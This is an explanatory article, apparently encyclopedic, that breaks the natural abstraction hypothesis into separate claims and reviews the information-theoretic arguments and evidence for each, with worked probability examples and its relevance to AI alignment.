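# The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: its different claims and the evidence for each

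## What abstractions are and why some might be natural

The natural abstraction hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that the world has high-level summaries, such as "tree" or "temperature", which many different minds will come to use because of how the world is, whatever the minds are made of. These minds include humans, other animals and artificial neural networks. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want), set out the hypothesis in 2021. It uses ideas from statistical physics and information theory, and it reopens an old philosophical dispute over whether human categories follow divisions in nature.

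### Throwing information away

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and discards the rest. For example, one mole of helium gas in a sealed box contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and a full description would list three numbers for each atom's position and three for its velocity. But three numbers are enough to calculate the pressure and temperature: the total energy, the number of atoms and the volume of the box. If the helium has 3,740 joules of thermal energy and the box holds 24.6 litres, the pressure is about one atmosphere for nearly every arrangement of atoms that fits those three numbers.

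Wentworth's other stock example, from *Anatomy of a Gear*, is a gear turning in a gearbox. If the gear has n atoms, their velocities alone make up 3n numbers. Each atom's vibration correlates with its neighbours', but the correlation fades over a short distance, so measuring every atom in one small patch of metal reveals almost nothing about the atoms in a distant patch except their average motion. The average motion of the measured patch shows how fast the gear is turning, which determines the average motion of every other patch and of the gears that mesh with this one. For predicting the rest of the gearbox, a single number, the speed of rotation, therefore replaces the 3n velocities. If the question is about position, that number is the angle of rotation.

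Neither summary is enough to answer every question. *Anatomy of a Gear* acknowledges that predicting the sound an object makes when a hammer strikes it requires knowing how its small parts vibrate. Average concentrations describe a well-mixed fluid, but not a layer of oil on water. These summaries are still useful because so few numbers are enough to answer a broad range of questions.

Defining an abstraction as a summary that answers a range of questions requires specifying which questions, since any summary answers some. Wentworth chooses them in advance by distance: an abstraction of a system keeps the information relevant to things "far away" from it and drops what matters only nearby. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, he explained that this distance need not be spatial. He pictures the world as a web of causes in which each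 thing directly affects only its neighbours, and draws a series of nested boundaries around the system. The system's influence must cross each boundary in turn to reach anything outside them. Something is "far away" if it lies beyond many of these boundaries, whether in space, in time or along a more abstract chain of causes.

A computer is another example, with several layers of abstraction. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) points out that one can ignore the electrons in a chip and track only voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as an idealised logical circuit, and still predict what the computer will do in most cases. Sometimes the abstraction leaks, as when a stray voltage makes a calculation come out wrong, but this is rare in a good abstraction.

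In symbols, write X for the detailed state of the system, Y for anything far away, and f(X) for the summary. The requirement is

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

where P(Y | X) is the probability of Y for someone who knows X. A forecaster who has only the summary does as well as one who has every detail.

### Five terms from probability

The mathematics behind the hypothesis uses five standard ideas, and one toy example can illustrate all of them. A bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it twice.

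A latent variable is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains the variables people do observe. In the coin example, which coin came out of the bag is a latent variable with two possible values, and the two flips are the observed variables. Temperature can be a latent variable in a model of a gas.

Before the first flip, the chance that the second will land heads is 50%. If the first lands heads, the chance rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because a head is evidence for the heads-heavy coin. The flips therefore depend on each other. Once the observer learns which coin it is, the dependence disappears. With the heads-heavy coin, for example, the second flip has a 90% chance of heads whatever the first one showed. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third, as the flips are given the coin, if learning one doesn't change the forecast of the other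 for someone who already knows the third. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses many rolls of a die of unknown bias as its standard case. The early rolls help predict the later ones only through what they reveal about the bias.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose outcomes have probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over the outcomes. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, a flip of the 90% coin has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Knowing one variable can reduce the uncertainty about another. Wentworth and Lorell use the entropy that remains to measure how far the first variable falls short of determining the second. If none remains, the first determines the second completely.

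Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another. Seeing the first flip lowers the entropy of the second from 1 bit to 0.68 bits, so their mutual information is 0.32 bits. For someone who already knows the coin, the mutual information is zero, which means the flips are conditionally independent given the coin.

The last of the five, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation, it is the sum of P log₂(P/Q) over the outcomes, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Treating the 90% coin as fair gives a divergence of 0.53 bits per flip, while treating a fair coin as the 90% coin gives 0.74, so the order matters. Modeling the pair of flips as two independent fair flips gives 0.32 bits, which equals their mutual information, because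 mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. KL divergence is useful because hardly anything in nature is exactly independent of anything else. It lets us say that an independence condition holds to within, for example, a hundredth of a bit, and then ask how much of a theorem still holds with that error.

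The gear's rotation plays roughly the same role for patches of its metal as the coin does for the flips. Two far-apart patches share information, and nearly all of it is about the rotation. According to *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, the small-scale rattling in one patch is statistically independent of the rattling in the other, given the rotation.

### The hypothesis and the argument for it

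Wentworth (2021) stated the hypothesis in two parts in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong dated 6 April. The first is that our physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems the information relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself, and that the resulting summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that these abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to reason with approximately the same ones. These two parts contain several separate claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

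He presented all this as an empirical question that nobody yet had the tools to test. The "holy grail" of his project was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in any environment and write them out in a standard format. Researchers could then run it on the real world and check whether its output included trees and cars.

The informal case for expecting different minds to use similar abstractions starts from size. Any mind is vastly smaller than the world it has to deal with, so it must leave out almost everything. Some abstractions are much better than others, since a mind that left things out at random would lose crucial facts and keep useless ones. Which facts are worth keeping depends on what the mind has to predict, but minds with different aims may still need much the same information, because most detail is lost close to its source and any prediction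 at a distance has to rely on the little that remains. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, because noise swamps the hairs' small effects before they make any difference to the mouse that it could foresee. The same would hold for an animal or machine near the cat with quite different aims. Wentworth's main explanation for this loss of detail is chaos, the rapid growth of tiny uncertainties.

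This argument seems strong as an explanation of why no sensible mind tracks the thermal jitter of a particular atom in a particular gear. It is weaker on the facts that do get through. There may still be a great many of these, and different minds might select or group them differently. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly think it is clear that most possible abstractions are useless to everyone, but much less clear how far the abstractions of different systems overlap.

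Wentworth has two further considerations, one of which is the success of science. An early investigator timing a sled on a slope could have listed billions of variables that might matter, from the weight of the sled to the phase of the moon, yet controlling a dozen or so gives a consistent speed. He takes this to be typical across the sciences. His sample probably reflects some selection, since scientists make the most progress where a few variables suffice, and such cases are less common in the social sciences.

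The other reason to think some abstractions might be natural is that children can more or less learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2 to the power of a million possible images of a million bits, and a rule for "apple" has to give a yes or no for each. A learner who began with every possible rule open would therefore need around 2 to the power of a million labelled examples. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth concluded that children must already have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word, and that natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from. It is hard to deny that some such list exists, but it could have a different source. Human children share a brain design as well as a world, and a list built into the brain would explain quick word learning equally well.

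### Why alignment researchers took an interest

People care about other people, trees, windows and, in Wentworth's example, their pants, but not about fluctuations of quantum fields. Human values are in this sense defined over abstractions, and giving an AI system a goal such as "keep the trees alive" requires it to have something that corresponds to "tree". A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. If an AI system picks out the bottle as people do without being told to, researchers can hope to find the concept inside the system and refer to it. The search for human values also becomes much smaller, because it only needs to cover goals about macroscopic things. If the system's concepts are very different from human ones, an instruction that mentions trees may refer to something else.

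This would let people use concepts an AI system already has, such as its concept of a tree, to specify what they want it to care about, but it would not make the system care about those things.

### Natural kinds and Quine's problem

Philosophers have argued for much longer over a related question, whether our classifications follow divisions in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that follows how nature itself is structured and does not depend on what people do or care about. Samples of zinc plausibly form a natural kind, while a group made up of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar does not. Naturalists hold that some of our classifications do follow natural divisions, while conventionalists reply that a chemist's groupings are no more privileged than a cook's. John Dupré takes an intermediate position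 called promiscuous realism, which holds that the divisions are real but that there are countless sets of them that cut across one another, and that the set a person uses depends on their purpose. For example, gardeners count calla lilies as lilies while botanists put them outside the lily genus, and on Dupré's view neither group is wrong.

Much of the interest in natural kinds comes from their link to prediction. Someone who has melted one sample of zinc knows the melting point of the next, whereas someone who has examined one round green thing (a category from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science) knows very little about another. This is close to Wentworth's thinking, and Chan, Lang and Jenner liken the idea that many systems learn similar abstractions to the naturalist position. But natural abstractions and natural kinds may not match exactly. The three think cars are probably a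 natural abstraction, just as trees are, while philosophers dispute whether an artefact can be a natural kind. And if Dupré is right that the world has countless equally real sets of divisions, two minds could easily use different ones, which would count against Wentworth's view without refuting it.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a sharper difficulty, which Wentworth and Lorell discuss at the start of their paper. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have quite different internal structures. The coins show how easily this happens. One person explains the pairs of flips by a hidden choice between two biased coins. Another supposes, without a hidden coin, that the first flip is fair and the second matches it 82% of the time. Both expect two heads in 41% of cases, two tails in 41%, and each mixed result in 9%. No number of pairs can distinguish the two models,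 yet only the first contains the concept of "the heads-heavy coin".

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, did not count theories as rivals if they differ only in vocabulary. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, for example, produces a text that formally contradicts the original but expresses the same theory. Quine left open whether every theory has a rival that matches its predictions and differs from it by more than vocabulary. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, has since proved that such rivals exist for all consistent theories whose axioms a computer could list and which postulate infinitely many theoretical entities.

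Such a proof shows that the rivals exist, so accurate prediction alone cannot guarantee shared concepts. Any argument for convergence needs a further premise about the world or about the minds. But the proof gives no reason to think that a brain or a trained network, with limited memory and noisy data, would ever learn one of these rivals, and Wentworth and Lorell observe that in practice people do understand each other's words.

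## The separate claims made under one name

Wentworth's 2021 post also divided the two-part hypothesis into three sub-claims. The first part contains abstractability, the claim that the information relevant far away is low-dimensional, and human-compatibility, the claim that the resulting summaries are people's everyday concepts. Whether abstractability is true does not depend on any minds existing, so "the environment claim" is a more descriptive name for it. The second part is convergence, the claim that many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries.

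He classed the environment claim and the human-compatibility claim as empirical. To test them, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail and compute which information about it matters at a distance. They could then count the dimensions of that information and check whether the information matches the objects a person would pick out. He thought the convergence claim was more mathematical, because ideally someone would prove which minds learn which abstractions in which environments. Experiments would help mainly by showing which theorems to aim for, and he wasn't yet sure what those theorems should be. Even a proven theorem would cover only the minds that satisfy its assumptions, and researchers would still need experiments to find out whether a brain or a trained network satisfies them.

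The human-compatibility claim can mean either that people already use every natural abstraction or that most everyday concepts are natural abstractions. A reader of Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis: project update* objected that the claim must be wrong. Science tries to find the abstractions that best describe the world, so if people already used them in daily life, science would take little effort and would be finished by now. This is a good objection to the first version but not to the second, since there could be many other natural abstractions, such as entropy, that nobody used until scientists found them. Alignment researchers need only the second version, because an instruction to keep the trees alive only requires "tree" to be natural.

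### The breakdown of 2023

By 2023 Wentworth had written many posts, and Chan, Lang and Jenner thought readers could too easily confuse his conjectures, proofs and intuitions. *Natural Abstractions* separates two main claims. The Universality Hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis describes those abstractions mathematically, as functions of information that is repeated in many places or conserved. Each has four parts, numbered 1a to 1d and 2a to 2d. A background claim, numbered 0, is that our universe allows good abstractions at all, and some version of it is uncontentious.

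Claim 1a, the convergence claim, is that most minds learn some subset of a relatively small body of information. One mind may track a gear's position and speed, another its mass and a third its temperature. The claim is weaker than it may sound, because minds that learn entirely different subsets would still satisfy it. It's also vague about which minds it covers. Wentworth's guess was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", meant to include brains, which evolution shaped by small changes, and neural networks, which training adjusts a little at a time.

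Claim 1b is the discreteness claim, that natural abstractions are separate options with no continuum between them. Write ω for the gear's speed of rotation and T for its temperature. A mind could track both, or it could track only the mixture aω + bT for some numbers a and b. Varying a and b smoothly gives a continuous family of possible abstractions, each keeping slightly different information. According to the discreteness claim, minds in practice use ω and T rather than the mixtures. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow that slightly different abstractions may be best for different minds, as long as there is no continuum from one natural abstraction to another.

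Wentworth illustrated this with points on a page that form six clumps, in two rows of three. One program for grouping points might find all six clumps, another only the two rows, and another only the three columns. They would disagree slightly about which group the points at the edges belong to, but no set of programs would give a smooth range of answers from two groups to six. That seems right for this picture, because the clumps have gaps between them. If the points were spread evenly over the page, each program would divide them differently. The example shows what discreteness would look like, but it assumes that the world has such gaps.

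Claim 1c, the learnability claim, is that a general-purpose mind can in principle learn any natural abstraction. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn the concept from very few examples after moving somewhere cold. If the claim holds generally, people should be able to understand the natural abstractions that an advanced AI system uses, except any that are too detailed to fit in a human brain. If the claim is false, the system might use natural abstractions that no person could understand.

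Claim 1d is that humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of minds that use natural abstractions. *Natural Abstractions* equates the part about humans with Wentworth's human-compatibility, though the two differ slightly, because people could use some natural abstractions while most of their everyday concepts were not natural abstractions. The part about models is the convergence claim applied to machines. Wentworth had written less about this part, but any use of the hypothesis in AI alignment depends on it.

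The second group of claims begins with 2a, the redundancy claim, that natural abstractions are functions of information repeated in many parts of a system. One example is the gear's speed of rotation, ω, which can be determined from any small patch of the metal. The claim does not imply that every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction. Temperature, T, is redundant too, so the mixture aω + bT is a function of redundant information, yet nobody thinks it is a natural abstraction. Even if the redundancy claim is correct, it is therefore not enough to determine which functions minds will use.

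Claim 2b is that one of two formal definitions captures this redundancy. The first defines it as the information that survives when parts of the system are repeatedly re-randomised, conditional on the rest. The second uses the smallest latent variable that makes the parts independent of one another. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident of 2b than of most of the other claims. If both definitions failed, 2a could still be true under a better one.

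The last two claims, 2c and 2d, belong with the environment claim. Claim 2c is that most information in our universe is not redundant. This makes 2a interesting, because if nearly everything were redundant, it would be no surprise that natural abstractions were too. Claim 2d is that most information is not redundant because local interactions, noise and chaos destroy most detail close to its source.

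People can easily mistake support for one claim for support for another, as an example from Wentworth's own writing shows. After working out some early theorems, he wrote that the environment claim was "now basically proven", although he added that he hadn't yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that the claim is about low dimension, so the theorems left out the part that needed proof. Wentworth has since agreed that he overstated this. The three also pointed out that no theorem at the time implied any part of the Universality Hypothesis or showed that natural abstractions are discrete. They thought people should judge most of these claims on other grounds, such as examples and experiments.

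### How the claims come apart

The environment claim can be true even if minds do not converge. Suppose an object has about 10²³ variables, but only 1,000 numbers matter at a distance. That would confirm the environment claim. But if two minds can each hold only ten of those numbers and choose them at random, they will have none in common about 90% of the time. Convergence also requires a reason for minds to choose the same numbers.

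Wentworth gave a reason in a reply to a comment on the *project update*. He argued that the information available at a distance is a property of the universe more than of the observer, much as conservation of energy is. Aliens with very different theories of physics would still have conservation of energy somewhere in their predictions, perhaps only implicitly, because otherwise the predictions would be wrong. This first claim is about the environment. He then added that much of the internal structure of the aliens' physics should match ours, because they would face similar limits on computation. This second claim is about minds, and it could be false even if the first is true.

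Minds could also converge for reasons that have little to do with the environment. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two explanations that researchers have proposed for similarities between neural networks. The simplicity-bias hypothesis is that the standard training method tends to find structurally simple representations, whatever the task. The multitask hypothesis is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, so networks that must do more have fewer options. The multitask explanation would suit Wentworth's view, provided that the tasks are varied and come from the world. Simplicity bias fits his view less well, because if networks agree only because the same training method favours the same representations, a mind that developed in some other way might not share their abstractions, and those abstractions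 would not be natural.

Convergence also does not imply human-compatibility. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which asks whether people can translate the distinctions that language models draw, notes that two independently trained systems could arrive at the same internal distinction even if it had no adequate description in human terms. Agreement among a thousand networks would be evidence for convergence, but it would not make the distinction any easier to translate into English. Conversely, some everyday concepts are probably not natural. One participant in a discussion of the hypothesis gave the example of the metre. Other cultures have used yards, cubits and stadia, and if history ran again we would expect different units, but people would still have the concept of distance and would still think that trees are taller than grass.

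In 2021 a commenter on Wentworth's original post proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis". The useful version is that some simple summaries work well for prediction, and the success of science supports it. The unique version is that there is only one natural set of such summaries, so people and AI systems will end up with the same abstractions. The commenter believed only the useful version, because different languages, cultures and academic fields produce different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. Competing schools within one science also seemed to be a problem for the unique version. The commenter was still hopeful about alignment, because an AI system might collect enough useful abstractions that the human ones would be among them, and researchers could then look for those.

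Wentworth's position lies between the two. He thinks that the environment determines which abstractions are available, and that a mind's values and experience affect only which of these it uses. An alien that watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, but if it did have one, it would be exactly the same as ours. On this view, two cultures with different concepts have chosen different items from the same list. That is a reasonable answer as long as the list is short and its items are clearly distinct. If the list included every way any culture has ever divided things up, no disagreement between cultures could count against the view, and the unique version would be no different from the useful one.

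### Why the same behaviour is not enough

In 2021, a reader suggested testing convergence by checking whether different systems make the same predictions and recommend the same actions. Wentworth answered that the hypothesis is specifically about the structures that systems use internally, and that two systems can behave in exactly the same way with very different structures inside. The two explanations of the coin flips, for example, make identical forecasts. Similarly, a program that stores the correct move for every position in a simple game can play as well as one that follows a general rule, without representing the rule anywhere.

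The difference matters in practice for alignment because a system may answer questions about trees well without containing a concept of a tree that researchers can refer to. Matching behaviour is still some evidence for such a concept, since a system with limited memory can't store an answer for every case and must rely on some summary. But several different summaries might produce the same behaviour.

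Two minds may store the same information and still not share a concept. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one mind stores X and another stores the scrambled version of X, their mutual information is as high as it can be, because each version completely determines the other. Yet the second mind can't in practice work out X. When people say that two minds have the same concept, they also mean that translating between them would be fairly easy, and information theory by itself doesn't capture how easy a translation is. So a measurement that finds information about trees somewhere inside a network doesn't show that the network has a concept of a tree that people could use.

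### The dispute of November 2024

A discussion on LessWrong in November 2024 showed that people who accepted the hypothesis did not all accept the same claims. *Abstractions are not Natural*, the post that began it, argues that when minds share abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the minds are similar, not because of any fact about the world. To explore what would refute the hypothesis, the post considers four ways minds can differ: their senses, their surroundings, the pressures and physical limits that shaped them, and their goals. For each, it describes systems that would form different abstractions and predicts that defenders would find a reason not to count them.

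If every such reason becomes a condition of the hypothesis, it applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. The author compared this to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", which covers only identical minds, but also suggested some better responses. Defenders could name particular abstractions that survive all four kinds of difference. They could define "similar" precisely, so that, for example, a small change in a mind's goals would change its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in its abstractions would require vastly different goals. Or they could keep the idea that the world has an objective set of abstractions and give up the idea that most minds will use it. The author compared this last option to general relativity, which may be objectively the right way to think about gravity even though many intelligent beings will never need or learn it.

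According to the most detailed reply, convergence requires only one of the four conditions, that minds deal with mostly the same environment. They don't need similar senses. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as our abilities grew. Minds don't need similar goals or pressures either, and a failure to converge when these differ is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. However, the goals and pressures must reward fairly general abilities, and the system must have acquired them. The reasoning was that a mind can do without natural abstractions only by being wrong or by using an enormous amount of computation or data, so nearly all highly capable minds will use them. Weaker minds will use some of them, and should pick from the same separate options because natural abstractions are discrete.

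This answers the author's question and makes the convergence claim easier to refute than the author had assumed. But the proviso could still make the claim impossible to refute if researchers treat the absence of the expected abstractions as proof that a system lacks general abilities. To avoid this, they would have to measure the system's abilities separately, on a wide range of tasks, before looking at its concepts.

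Another defender argued that the Redundant Information Hypothesis and proofs about what environments are like do the "heavy lifting", rather than the convergence part. The author found this confusing. In the author's conversations about the subject, the author would remark that many systems don't seem to converge, the other person would agree that this was obvious, and the conversation would move to some other feature of the hypothesis as if nothing had counted against it. Yet the best-known statements of the hypothesis all include convergence, and the author quoted three of them. The author suggested that people might stop using the name and "just discuss what we think is true about the world", and asked what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if systems that don't converge were not.

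The defender replied that a failure of different AI systems to converge in how they represent reality would be evidence against the hypothesis. But the defender also thought the hypothesis was true only under restricted assumptions, and that the open question was how restricted they were. The two defenders were therefore making different claims. One expected nearly all highly capable minds to converge, whatever their goals. The other relied mainly on claims about environments, and expected convergence where certain conditions hold. Results about environments can't answer an objection about minds, and the author's examples of minds that don't converge don't count against the claim about environments.

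### What would count for and against each claim

The author's question has a different answer for each claim.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | Often cited, but does not bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment claim | For many ordinary systems, a few numbers predict distant events about as well as the full detailed state does | Many ordinary systems whose distant effects depend on a summary nearly as large as the system | Two neural networks with similar representations; a proof that some information survives at a distance, with no limit on how much |
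| Redundancy claim | The concepts that varied minds share turn out to be recoverable from many separate parts of the things they describe | A concept that varied minds share but that depends on information found in only one place | A redundant quantity that no mind uses, since the claim doesn't cover every redundant quantity |
| Convergence claim | Capable minds with different goals, senses, designs and data use the same internal summaries | Equally capable minds in the same environment use unrelated summaries | Identical answers or actions; proofs about environments alone |
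| Discreteness claim | The concepts of many minds fall into separate groups, with almost nothing in between | Concepts change smoothly into one another as goals or data change | A high average similarity between two representations, which a continuum could also produce |
| Learnability claim | General-purpose minds quickly pick up unfamiliar concepts from other kinds of mind once they have a use for them | A general-purpose mind with enough memory, data and reason to learn such a concept still fails | A person who has never seen snow and has no concept of it |
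| Human-compatibility claim | A method that finds natural abstractions without human labels returns mostly everyday concepts, such as trees and cars, when researchers apply it to everyday things | Most everyday concepts turn out to depend on human history or biology, and the method doesn't return them | Networks that agree with one another on distinctions nobody has compared with human concepts |

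Many observations are only weak evidence about a claim, and a table can't show how weak. According to one participant in the 2024 discussion, people can communicate partly because their minds are alike and partly because they share an environment, and the hypothesis is that the environment accounts for more of this. To test a comparative claim like this, we have to compare how probable an observation is if the environment is responsible with how probable it is if something else is. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds.

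Suppose a researcher finds similar representations in two networks that learned from overlapping data. As an illustration, say the chance of this finding is 0.95 if the world forces minds to converge and 0.90 if the shared data alone explains the similarity. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should raise their confidence in the first from 50% to about 51%.

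Suppose instead that the two networks had separate data and different sensors, such as a camera for one and sonar for the other. Similar representations would then be much more surprising if the world did not force convergence. Their probability might be 0.8 if it did and 0.2 if it did not. That ratio of 4 would raise the same person's confidence from 50% to 80%. About 26 of the weaker findings would have the same effect, but only if they were independent, and studies of networks with much the same data and design are not independent of one another.

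When the data overlaps, a failure to find similarity would be stronger evidence than a success. The chance of failure is 0.05 if the world forces convergence and 0.10 if only the shared data matters, so a failure would halve the odds that the world forces convergence, lowering its probability from 50% to 33%. But failures should be rare under either explanation, which limits how much we can expect to learn from these experiments.

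Besides shared data, a shared design could also explain why networks resemble each other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. The trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random settings scored 0.864. Networks that have learned nothing about the world can evidently score high, so a high score does little to distinguish convergence from a shared design unless the researcher also reports the score for untrained networks.

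## Whether distant parts of the world share little information

Physics gives good reasons to think that most detail about a system is lost before it reaches anywhere distant. The environment claim also requires that little information remain, which is a separate question that Wentworth's theorems don't settle.

### How detail disappears

Physical influences are local. A rattle in one tooth of a gear can affect something across the room only by passing through the neighbouring metal and then the air, and each layer it crosses adds disturbances that nobody is tracking. Wentworth's 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem* uses the example of estimating a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Random air currents make the estimate less accurate, and there are more of them over a longer distance. The air is also cooler than the toaster, but the person measuring can correct for that if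 the difference is predictable.

Chaos makes the loss much faster. Suppose that each collision between gas molecules multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by 100. An error of one part in 10²⁰ then grows as large as the direction itself after ten collisions, and a molecule of air at room pressure collides billions of times a second. Quantum uncertainty alone is enough to start this process. But collisions only move energy between molecules, so the total energy of an insulated box stays the same, as do the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth and Lorell later described average energy as the link between a gas's detailed states at two well-separated times, with chaos quickly wiping out all other information.

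A gas is an unusually favourable example because it mixes so thoroughly. A general argument also has to cover things like scratches on a stone or letters on a page, which can last for centuries even though they are not conserved quantities in the physicist's sense.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth named his theorem after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. M₀ is the detailed state of a system, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the states of the successive boundaries around it. These states form a Markov chain, meaning each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The proof has four steps.

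1. Passing a message on can't add information about where it came from. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ, written I(M₀; Mₙ), therefore never rises as n grows. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information can't fall below zero. If it starts out finite, it must approach some limit, so the amount lost per step shrinks towards nothing.
3. The loss between Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), which is what Mₙ could still reveal about M₀ to someone who already knows Mₙ₊₁. Once this is close to zero, both layers give nearly the same forecast of the original state: P(M₀ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁).
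4. Call this forecast fₙ(Mₙ). It contains everything in Mₙ that bears on M₀, and in the limit it passes from layer to layer unchanged.

Wentworth calls the equality fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) a deterministic constraint. His post argued for it in the case where the information has completely stopped falling, and *Natural Abstractions* formally proved the general case.

For example, suppose M₀ consists of two independent fair bits, A and B. Each layer copies A exactly but flips B with probability 0.1. After n steps, B has its original value with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is about 55% after ten steps. B carries 0.53 bits of information about its original value after one step, 0.08 bits after five and about 0.008 bits after ten, while A still carries exactly 1 bit. The total therefore falls from 2 bits towards 1. The forecast gives A's value with certainty at every step, and its odds on B approach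 even.

Information can also survive when no single step is exact. *The Telephone Theorem* describes someone who cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, then repeats this with each new piece, making a small random error in every cut. With only one copy per round, the errors would build up until no information about the original length remained. With two copies, the number of pieces doubles every round, so each round's errors cancel more in the average. If one cut has an error of variance σ², the average picks up σ²/2 in the first round, σ²/4 in the second and σ²/8 in the third, for a total of σ² over infinitely many rounds. The average is therefore always at least as good as one imperfect measurement of the original. In this example some information is lost early and the rest lasts for ever, whereas Wentworth summarised his theorem as showing that information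 is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run".

### Why the theorem does not give a small summary

Now suppose that M₀ consists of a million bits and that every layer copies all of them exactly. The mutual information is then a million bits at every distance. It never rises, it has a limit, and the forecast passes on unchanged, so this chain satisfies the theorem, as does the one with two bits, even though the summary is as large as the system. The theorem also holds for a chain that loses everything. It guarantees that the loss eventually levels off, but sets no upper limit on how much information remains.

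Living things come fairly close to the million-bit case. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, and a parent passes on each letter with an error rate of around one in a hundred million. Wentworth has described the typical DNA sequence of a kind of tree as a summary too large for a human brain. A few billion letters is still far fewer than the roughly 10²⁹ atoms in a one-tonne tree, so this case fits the environment claim as he worded it. It gives much less support to the argument from that claim to convergence, because minds with room for only a few of these facts may choose different ones.

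Another gap is that *The Telephone Theorem*, as one reader pointed out, keeps M₀ fixed and summarises the distant layer to guess M₀. An abstraction of a gear has to do the reverse and summarise the gear to predict many distant things. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but the summaries may differ in size. There are also many ways to draw a series of boundaries around a gear, and different facts might get through each series. Wentworth listed this as an open question. Even if each series let through only three numbers, a thousand series could let through three thousand in total.

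Wentworth has explained why he called the environment claim "basically proven" despite these gaps. Familiar examples from physics have few conserved quantities, so for a while he thought that deterministic constraints practically implied a low-dimensional summary. He now thinks that inference is arguably "not true in general at all".

### The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Even when a small summary is known, the details may still have a complicated distribution. In Wentworth's example of a chair, the space needed to list the probability of every combination of states for its small patches of wood grows exponentially with the number of patches. He hoped an older theorem from statistics would show that such distributions usually have a compact form.

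Suppose someone takes a thousand measurements from a normal distribution without knowing its mean or variance. The sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares hold everything the data can reveal about both, and the summary is still two numbers long after a million measurements. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, runs this reasoning backwards. Under certain technical conditions, if independent measurements have a summary that stays the same length however many of them there are, their distribution must have the form

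P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ) · T(x)) / Z(θ).

Here θ is the unknown quantity, T(x) is the short list of features in the summary, η(θ) gives each feature a weight, h(x) is a baseline, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Distributions of this form make up the exponential family. One example is the standard distribution for molecules in a gas at a fixed temperature, where the feature is energy.

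Measurements of neighbouring patches of wood are not independent, so Wentworth generalised the theorem to networks in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. The conclusion is the same except for a limited number of terms, which may have any form. If this result applied to natural abstractions, a computer could store an abstraction as a few features and weights. Wentworth suspected that the features would be the conserved quantities from the Telephone Theorem, as they are for a gas.

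To make this connection, Wentworth needed to replace θ with redundant information (roughly, what many parts of a system each reveal) and show that the network would stay sparse once that information was known. Chan, Lang and Jenner formalised the generalised theorem, but they report that Wentworth's proof of this extra step was wrong. He told them he put an 80% chance on the statement itself being false.

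Success would not have established the environment claim either, because the theorem assumes that a low-dimensional summary exists. A low-dimensional θ does not guarantee one. The centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but the shortest summary that keeps all the information the data contain about it is the full list of measurements in order of size. Distant regions could similarly depend on one shared quantity while the evidence about it could not be compressed without loss. Wentworth has acknowledged that he had tended to confuse a low-dimensional θ with a low-dimensional summary.

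### Measuring the summary in simulations

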